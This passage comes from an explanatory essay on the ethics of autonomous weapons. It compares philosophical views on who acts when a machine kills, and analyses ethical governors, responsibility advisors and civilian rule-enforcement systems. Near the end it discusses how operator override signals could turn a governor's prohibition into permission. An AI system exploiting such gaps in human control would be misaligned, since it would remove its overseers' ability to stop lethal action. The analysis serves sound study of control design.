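Skerker and colleagues acknowledge that their account of equality is controversial. They mainly want to explain why people find these weapons repugnant, and they take no position on whether objections like theirs outweigh the lives that machines might save. They say that one of them does not find death by robot worse than death at the hands of a terrorist.

### The ability not to fire

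A soldier who finds the man sleeping by the wall may lawfully shoot him but might feel pity and leave him alone. Leveringhaus thinks armies lose this ability to refuse when they replace soldiers with machines. Once an autonomous weapon has chosen someone, it carries out its programming, and nobody is left to revise the decision to kill.

Arkin noted how few soldiers fired their weapons in the Second World War, and Leveringhaus sees some good in such reluctance to fire. Arkin's governor, by contrast, never holds fire on a man its rules require it to engage.

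Leveringhaus thinks killing the sleeping man may be permissible, though sparing him may still be better. He does not claim that the man has a right to mercy, so he accepts that lives saved elsewhere could outweigh the loss of human agency, but he thinks defenders of the weapons have to show that the savings are large. Suppose programmers made a weapon spare one lawful target in ten at random. It would save some lives, and the people it spared would have no less reason to be glad than if a soldier had spared them, but few would call it merciful. Leveringhaus presumably could not accept this substitute for human agency, though someone who thinks the loss is only a matter of lives could.

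Leveringhaus finds some other objections to autonomous weapons less persuasive. One is that a machine violates a soldier's dignity by picking him and not the man beside him. Leveringhaus replies that a mortar shell also kills whoever happens to be near, and often the only explanation for a soldier's death is that he was in the wrong place.

### Whether long-range missiles fail the same tests

If these arguments also condemned weapons that most people accept, we would have reason to doubt either the arguments or the weapons. Leveringhaus mentions NATO's bombing campaign during the war in Kosovo, when pilots flew at 15,000 feet, released bombs at coordinates they had been given, and never saw the people below. He doubts that the pilots were thinking mainly about the value of human life.

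Skerker and colleagues answer that the pilots at least could have thought about it. A missile officer on a submarine knows that he and his compatriots could be attacked too, and that the people he fires at value their lives as he values his. He also chooses the target, and the missile, like a rifle, only carries out his choice.

| Weapon | What settles who is attacked | Last chance for a person to decide not to kill |
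|---|---|---|
| Rifle | The soldier's aim | Pulling the trigger |
| Cruise missile | The officer's choice of a place | Usually the launch |
| Ordinary landmine | Who steps on it | Laying the mine, unless someone removes it |
| Autonomous weapon with no human oversight | The software, within limits that people set | Activating the weapon |

The missile therefore meets the requirement that somebody capable of moral reasons chose the target. It does less well on the ability not to fire. At 800 kilometres an hour, it would take an hour and a quarter to travel 1,000 kilometres, and the people at the target might surrender in the meantime. Leveringhaus accepts that by his standard, many established weapons are more troubling than people assume. He adds that if an autonomous weapon acts too fast for its operator to override it in practice, having an operator is not much better than having none.

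Landmines are a problem for Skerker and colleagues, who say that when a weapon lacks autonomy, its user does the targeting rather than the weapon. Using a crude mine would then comply with the contract, while using a mine that could recognise uniforms would breach it. To avoid this result, they would have to say that whoever lays a crude mine also fails to target its victims properly, but then the contract would rule out some non-autonomous weapons too.

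### The same target and a different act

Suppose a soldier and a machine each work out that an attack will kill three bystanders, conclude that this is proportionate, and attack in the same way. Skerker and colleagues hold that the two "would not be performing the same action". There are familiar cases like this. A police officer who locks a suspected burglar in a cell overnight may be making a lawful arrest, but a neighbour who locks him in an identical room for just as long is probably kidnapping him.

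If killing by a machine differs from killing by a soldier in this way, the fact that a soldier could permissibly have shot someone does not show that an officer may send a machine to shoot him. Arkin's proposal to judge robots by whether they obey the laws of war better than soldiers do would then leave out part of what makes a killing permissible. But two acts can differ without differing morally, as arrests by a tall police officer and a short one do. Whether the difference between the soldier and the machine matters morally depends on the arguments about reasons, respect and the contract, and in the target-centred tradition it may not matter at all.

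Even if it matters who kills and why, it does not follow that the machine acted wrongly. Skerker and colleagues say that a machine can have no permission to kill because it can have no duties. But something without duties cannot violate one either, so the weapon is neither permitted nor forbidden to shoot the firing man. The officer who sent it, not the weapon, breaks the contract.

The argument works only if the machine is enough of an agent that the officer does not himself count as targeting the enemy soldier, since otherwise the officer's own permission would cover the shot. Yet the machine must not be enough of an agent to have duties. Robillard denied that anything could meet both conditions. Skerker and colleagues think a sophisticated weapon could, because it might follow the rules of war well simply by seeing and reacting better than people do. That explains how a machine without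 moral understanding could perform well, but it does not show that the machine's choice of target stops being the officer's act. If the choice is still his act, he has shot an enemy soldier with a complicated weapon, and his own permission covers the shot.

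## What each view requires of an ethical governor's specification

A programmer has to decide what "permissible" applies to, even though philosophers disagree about it. Each rule in a governor has blanks for the software to fill in, and choosing those blanks commits the programmer to a view. Four forms of rule cover the views described so far.

| Rule | Form | View that it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Target rule | Engageable(target) | What critics of classification think many weapons use in effect |
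| Action rule | Permissible(action, target, situation) | Only actions are right or wrong, perhaps including a machine's |
| Named-person rule | Permissible(person, action, target, situation) | Only the people who deploy a machine act rightly or wrongly |
| Moral-performer rule | Permissible(performer, action, target, situation), but only if the performer can act for moral reasons | Who kills, and why, affects whether a killing is right |

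### A rule about targets

Under the simplest target rule, a person is engageable whenever the software labels him a combatant with enough certainty. Suppose the threshold is 95 per cent and the software labels the man by the wall a combatant with 96 per cent certainty. He is engageable. If he then drops his rifle and raises his hands, he is still a soldier in the same uniform, so the label stays the same and he remains engageable. The classification is correct, but the rule gives the wrong result because it doesn't take surrender into account.

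Relabelling a surrendering combatant as a noncombatant, as Arkin's prototype does, would leave a false record. A better fix is to allow the system to engage a person only if he is a combatant and is not *hors de combat*. This handles surrender if the sensors can recognise it. It still fails when there is a family in the house behind him, because a rule that mentions only the target must give the same answer for a rifle as for a bomb that could also kill the family. To handle that case, the programmers have to add the weapon and the house to the rule, which makes it an action rule.

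*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) gives a hypothetical example that comes close to a target rule. The weapon may act only if it can tell targets from non-targets with high confidence, using a classifier with an overall accuracy of at least 88 per cent. The example also scores proportionality, so the classifier's label is not the only factor. But the accuracy requirement protects people less than it seems to. In a town with 50 combatants and 950 civilians, a classifier that was right about 88 per cent of each group would flag 44 combatants and 114 civilians as targets.

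### Writing the action into the cultural-site rule

The prototype's formula for cultural sites mentions an identified target and a nearby landmark but no attack. With the action explicit, it becomes:

*Forbidden(a, t, s) if a is an attack on t, the software has identified t, and t is near a cultural landmark in situation s.*

This blocks the same attacks as before, but nobody could now read it as condemning the soldiers for attending a funeral. It also still blocks a single rifle shot at a soldier beside a museum. The prototype's verbal description forbids attacking cultural property, which suggests a different rule:

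*Forbidden(a, s) if a is directed at cultural property in situation s, or is likely to damage it.*

This version forbids firing a missile into the cemetery but might allow a rifle shot. The officers who wrote the real rules of engagement may have wanted to keep all fighting out of cemeteries. If so, the version about nearness is the right one. Making the action explicit helps the author notice the choice between the two versions, but doesn't settle it.

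*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten rules of engagement, all of them action rules, for a language model that makes decisions at a checkpoint. One forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Another requires current sensor data to justify any potentially harmful action, so the fact that the man by the wall was firing an hour ago would not be enough. Whatever interprets the sensor data must still make the difficult judgment of whether someone's intent is hostile.

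Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, give the action rule a more general form. In their architecture, a norm takes a state of the world *s* and an action *a* and returns "forbidden", "permitted" or "obligatory". A separate function *v* gives the same pair a number for how well the action serves some value, such as safety. The machine then looks for the action that

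maximises *v*(*s*, *a*), subject to (*s*, *a*) being acceptable under the norms.

A norm may not cover every pair, so the designer has to choose a default. A permissive default accepts any action that no norm forbids, while a restrictive default accepts only actions that a norm permits or requires. Suppose the man raises his hands to climb the wall, and no norm mentions climbing. The permissive default lets the weapon fire, but the restrictive default does not. Arkin's governor is stricter than either because it allows the weapon to fire only when an obligation requires it.

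Sileno and Zurek also treat virtue as the ability to combine several roles, such as parent and teacher, and settle conflicts between their demands. This captures part of what people mean by practical wisdom, but it leaves out what the person cares about, so a hypocrite who balanced his roles well would count as virtuous. The architecture is a sketch, and the paper reports no tests.

### Governors for machines that are not weapons

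Arkin and colleagues thought that robots in eldercare and childcare would also need moral enforcement, and several recent governors are for civilian machines. Test results for the civilian systems discussed below are not evidence about targeting, but they do show what designers choose to evaluate.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, describe a governor, using an AI therapist as their main example. It evaluates types of action, such as assessing a patient's risk of self-harm, instead of each small operation that produces the next few words. They cite the philosopher Donald Davidson's point that the same movement can be described as moving a finger, pulling a trigger or committing murder. A rule against murder is useless to software that receives only finger movements. One module works out which types of action are permissible,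 another chooses what to do, and a guard checks that the choice belongs to a permissible type. In a weapon, the guard's check would be the hardest step, because whether a shot is an attack on a surrendering man depends on facts that the sensors may miss. Jahn and colleagues treat the machine *as if* it were a moral agent without claiming that it is one, so a designer can evidently write action rules before anyone settles whether machines are moral agents.

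The governor for robot arms that Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026) present in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* evaluates a sentence. They trained a small language model on descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, then gave it descriptions of tasks for a simulated arm. The governor computes a risk score:

*R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2*U* + 0.2*V*

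Here *p* is the probability that the task is unsafe, *U* is one minus the probability of the model's most probable answer, and *V* is the variance of the probabilities. The arm does the task if *R* is below a set threshold and otherwise moves to a safe position. If the model assigns equal probability to safe and unsafe, *R* is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4. Oddly, with two possible answers, *V* is largest when the model assigns all the probability to one of them, so even a task rated safe with probability 1 gets a score slightly above zero.

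The model classified about 73 per cent of 2,782 descriptions correctly. It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable ones and missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, about a third. Its loss, a measure of error, roughly tripled on the validation examples while falling on the training examples, a sign that the model had partly memorised them. Even a perfect model could use only the information in the sentence, so it would give "Hand the patient the knife" the same score whether the patient was reaching for it or asleep.

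*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) does use rules that respond to the situation, in this case for a care robot that helps diabetes patients with exercise and meals. If a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot must explain why they have to wait. If the patient's blood sugar is low, it must instead give them an approved snack and inform the nurse. A robot that did nothing about the low blood sugar would break a rule, whereas Arkin's mapping never counts holding fire as unethical. A weapon that ought to save a family from a gunman would need a rule of this kind, so its governor would sometimes order an attack instead of only preventing one. That would make a mistake in the rules much more dangerous.

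De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions. The software produced the expected obligation every time, with an average delay of 76.1 milliseconds. This shows that the software follows its nine rules. Because the researchers supplied the conditions directly, the tests don't show whether the robot would notice low blood sugar. They also don't show whether the rules are good, although four experts reviewed them. The researchers point out that an incomplete set of rules could leave unethical behaviour uncorrected.

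### Scoring a whole history of behaviour

People usually call someone cruel or careless because of how he behaves over time. A governor that scored a long stretch of behaviour might therefore seem closer to judging an agent. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose something like this. At each time step *t*, their software adds up how badly the machine violates its norms, giving more weight to the more important ones, and calls the total *D*<sub>t</sub>. "Mechanical guilt" is the sum of these totals over time:

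*G* = *D*<sub>0</sub> + *γD*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*²*D*<sub>2</sub> + …

where *γ* is a discount factor of at most 1. A filter then changes each proposed action just enough to trade a smaller violation against a small departure from the original plan. Batzorig and colleagues simulated four agents crossing a shared space, in 200 runs. With the full filter, near-collisions fell from 18.7 to 2.4 per cent of time steps, and the task completion rate fell from 96.4 to 91.5 per cent.

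This score only adds up judgments about actions and has no term for why the machine acted. A long record is better evidence of character than one action, but the cruel gunner would still score zero if he never got the chance to fire, the same as a gunner who hates killing. The discounting is also a strange way to judge an agent, because it gives the earliest violations the most weight. If *γ* is 0.99, a violation at step 100 adds only about 37 per cent as much as the same violation at the start. So a machine that began badly and improved can score worse than one that began well and deteriorated, though most people would rather trust the one that improved.

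The simulation is more useful as a warning about governors that check each machine separately. When the filter applied only each agent's own norms, near-collisions barely fell, to 17.9 per cent. Adding norms about pairs of agents reduced them to 3.1 per cent. The same problem could arise with ten autonomous weapons if each one's governor approved an attack with low collateral damage and nobody added up the total.

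### Naming the person who acts

The named-person rule requires a human in the first blank, and Arkin and colleagues designed their responsibility advisor to supply one. Before a mission, an operator enters their name, military ID number and date of last training, which the system verifies. The operator chooses from missions that a commander has authorised, then reviews the obligations one by one, each with a plain explanation and related cases from the news. The advisor then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's last training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

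The governor attacks only when an obligation requires it, partly because Arkin and colleagues wanted each use of force to rest on something a person had read and accepted. They also assign responsibility to those who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code.

But the operator accepts an obligation such as engaging enemy convoys, not the particular strike that kills the people in the taxi. Someone who stands bail for a friend owes the money if the friend runs away, but she hasn't run away herself. In the same way, typing a name may determine who has to answer for a death without showing whose act it was. It also only partly answers Sparrow, who thought it unfair to punish commanders for choices they could not control. Accepting responsibility in advance makes the punishment less unfair, but it gives the commander no more control.

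The advisor's design is clearest about who acts when people override the governor. Two people must each authorise firing despite a prohibition, and Arkin and colleagues then regard the robot as an extension of the soldier rather than as autonomous. The system notifies military lawyers and international authorities. The technology writer Paul Hyman quotes Arkin's hope that this would discourage illegal attacks. A single operator can stop an attack that the governor permits.

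The published logic uses one override signal both to cancel permitted attacks and to allow forbidden ones, and the signal reverses the governor's output. This could be dangerous if an operator cancels a permitted attack and the governor then forbids it too, because a signal that is still on would turn the prohibition into permission. The two-person requirement would presumably prevent this, as long as the software applied it again whenever the governor's output changed. Arkin and colleagues say it may be wise to leave out the power to override prohibitions altogether, and under the checkpoint rules, operators cannot override the prohibitions in those rules.

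To test the advisor, an experimenter played a naive user in two scenarios, the funeral in the cemetery and an incident in which a helicopter pilot is told to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant rules in both, which shows that the screens work, but not that officers would think about them before clicking "next". Arkin and colleagues were still studying whether the advice changed people's decisions. According to Hyman, Arkin did not know whether the US Defense Department meant to use his architecture.

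A design from the Naval Postgraduate School in California can involve a person much closer to the strike. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) write missions as flow charts that officers can read. Each box is a goal, such as searching an area, with one arrow out for success, one for final failure, and one for when the robot detects that continuing would break an ethical constraint. A constraint can require the robot to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force. The commander's name could then go in the blank for that attack, not only for the mission.

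Brutzman and colleagues hold that only human beings can take on moral responsibility, so every failure must be traceable to a specific human. Their software can prove that no way of carrying out a mission would break the mission's constraints. However, the proof relies on a statement in the mission's data that the vehicle can recognise an approaching violation. If the data state that a robot can recognise surrender when it cannot, the proof still succeeds. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the vehicle can recognise violations.

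*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal registry that would tie each AI agent to a legal person, and software that would check the agent's acts against legal instruments before it performs them. The paper defines "AI agent" broadly enough to include autonomous weapons. But a company can be a legal person, so the registry might identify who pays compensation without identifying any human who acted.

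### A condition that no machine meets

With the moral-performer rule, the governor's answer follows from two premises:

1. An attack on a person is permissible only if its performer can act for moral reasons.
2. No machine can act for moral reasons.
3. So no machine's attack on a person is permissible.

The conclusion holds for every target, weapon and degree of certainty, even with perfect sensors. An engineer could replace the four checks in Arkin's governor with a lock that stops the weapon from attacking people, although the weapon might still shoot down missiles. If a future machine could act for moral reasons, the second premise would be false, and engineers would need a way to test for that ability.

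To exclude machines, a rule for autonomous weapons has to require a good reason for acting, not just the absence of a bad one. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* proposes an AI that can lock a gun held by a person. In simulations on a laptop, the software proved in less than a second that it must lock an attacker's gun, and in three seconds that it must let the police shoot him. Its conditions for allowing a shot include that the shooter intends none of the bad effects and would rather not have to act. People can meet or fail these conditions. But if a programmer copied "intends none of the bad effects" into a rule for autonomous weapons, a machine with no intentions would pass automatically.

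An absolute condition also goes further than Purves and colleagues do, since they allow that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh their objection. A rule based on their view would instead permit the weapon only if, in every 1,000 selections, it was likely to attack at least *m* fewer inappropriate targets than soldiers would. In Danaher's example the machine chooses 150 fewer, so it passes if *m* is 150 or less.

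### Three killings

Three cases show how the views differ. In the first, a weapon misclassifies a spade as a rifle and kills the man carrying it, who happens to be an enemy soldier in a farmer's coat. In the second, a weapon kills a farmer in an army-surplus jacket, on good evidence that he is a combatant. In the third, a soldier kills the same farmer on the same evidence. Nobody is negligent in the second or third case.

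| View | Weapon kills the soldier with the spade | Weapon kills the farmer | Soldier kills the farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only actions are right or wrong | Permissible on the facts, wrong on the evidence | Wrong on the facts, permissible on the evidence | The same verdict as for the weapon |
| Classification is already a moral judgment | The way of judging him was bad, though the label was true | Whoever set the threshold accepted some deaths like this | The soldier judged the farmer himself and can explain why |
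| A machine's action can be wrong | The weapon acted wrongly on the evidence only | The weapon acted wrongly on the facts, and nobody is to blame | The soldier acted wrongly on the facts but is not to blame |
| Only deployers act rightly or wrongly | The deployers did wrong if proper tests would have revealed the fault | The deployers acted permissibly on their evidence | The soldier acted permissibly on his evidence |
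| Who kills, and why, matters | There was an objection to sending the weapon, whatever it inferred | There was the same objection, however good the evidence | Permissible on the evidence, if the soldier could act for moral reasons |

If the governor recorded only whether the dead were combatants, its log would show the killing of the man with the spade as a success. Investigators could find the fault only if the governor also stored the evidence for each decision. The farmer's two deaths differ only in who killed him, so an action rule, which does not specify who performs the act, must treat them alike. Anyone who thinks the verdicts should differ needs a different form of rule.

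### Where the views part

| Views | Point on which they part | What bears on it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only / classification | Whether a label describes a man or already judges him | Army membership is a plain fact, but "militant" often is not | Whether people who disagree about the war label the same footage alike |
| Actions only / machine wrongdoing | Whether the weapon's shot is an action in the moral sense | Johnson requires an intention, and Floridi and Sanders do not | An agreed account of action, not an experiment |
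| Actions only / deployers only | Whether to judge the strike or the launch | The target may surrender in between | In each case, whether anyone could still have stopped the weapon |
| Actions only / who kills and why | Whether shots alike in target, evidence and effect can differ in permissibility | Thomson's bomber pilot suggests not, and the comparison of arrest with kidnapping suggests they can | A convincing case where only the killer's reasons differ, not his authority |
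| Classification / machine wrongdoing | Whether the wrong lies in the label or the shot | A false label on a man whom nobody attacks | Whether that man has a complaint, and against whom |
| Classification / deployers only | Which people made the decisive judgment | Who labelled the training data, set the threshold and chose the mission | Tracing those choices in each case |
| Classification / who kills and why | Whether a perfect classifier would remove the objection | Better accuracy reduces mistakes but supplies no moral reasons | Whether the objection survives if the weapon never misclassifies anyone |
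| Machine wrongdoing / deployers only | Whether a duty can bind something that cannot recognise duties | The three-year-old with the pistol, and Himma's argument | A clear case of wrongdoing without any grasp of duty, or a proof that there can be none |
| Machine wrongdoing / who kills and why | Whether the weapon does wrong, or only the officer who sends it | Skerker and colleagues deny that machines can have duties | The same question about duties |
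| Deployers only / who kills and why | Whether the machine's choice of target is still the officer's act | How well the officer can predict and control it | An account of when a delegated choice remains one's own |

Some of these disputes would hardly change what a governor blocks. Engineers would want to prevent another death like the farmer's in the same way whether the weapon or its deployers did wrong. That dispute mostly affects what investigators write in their report, and surveys of how people use "wrong" cannot settle it.

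It matters much more to an engineer whether the machine's choice is still the officer's act. If it is, the officer can be the person named, and a named-person rule may permit the attack. If the choice is the machine's own and the moral-performer rule is correct, the governor must refuse every attack on a person.

Researchers could get some evidence of whether officers choose an autonomous weapon's targets by giving them the rules for a simulated mission, showing them several hundred people the weapon might meet, and asking which ones it would attack. If the officers were nearly always right, it would be hard to deny that the machine's choices were theirs. It would be hard to claim this if they did no better than people who had never seen the rules. But even that result would not prove that the choices were the machine's own, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage also cannot predict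 whom the shells will kill.
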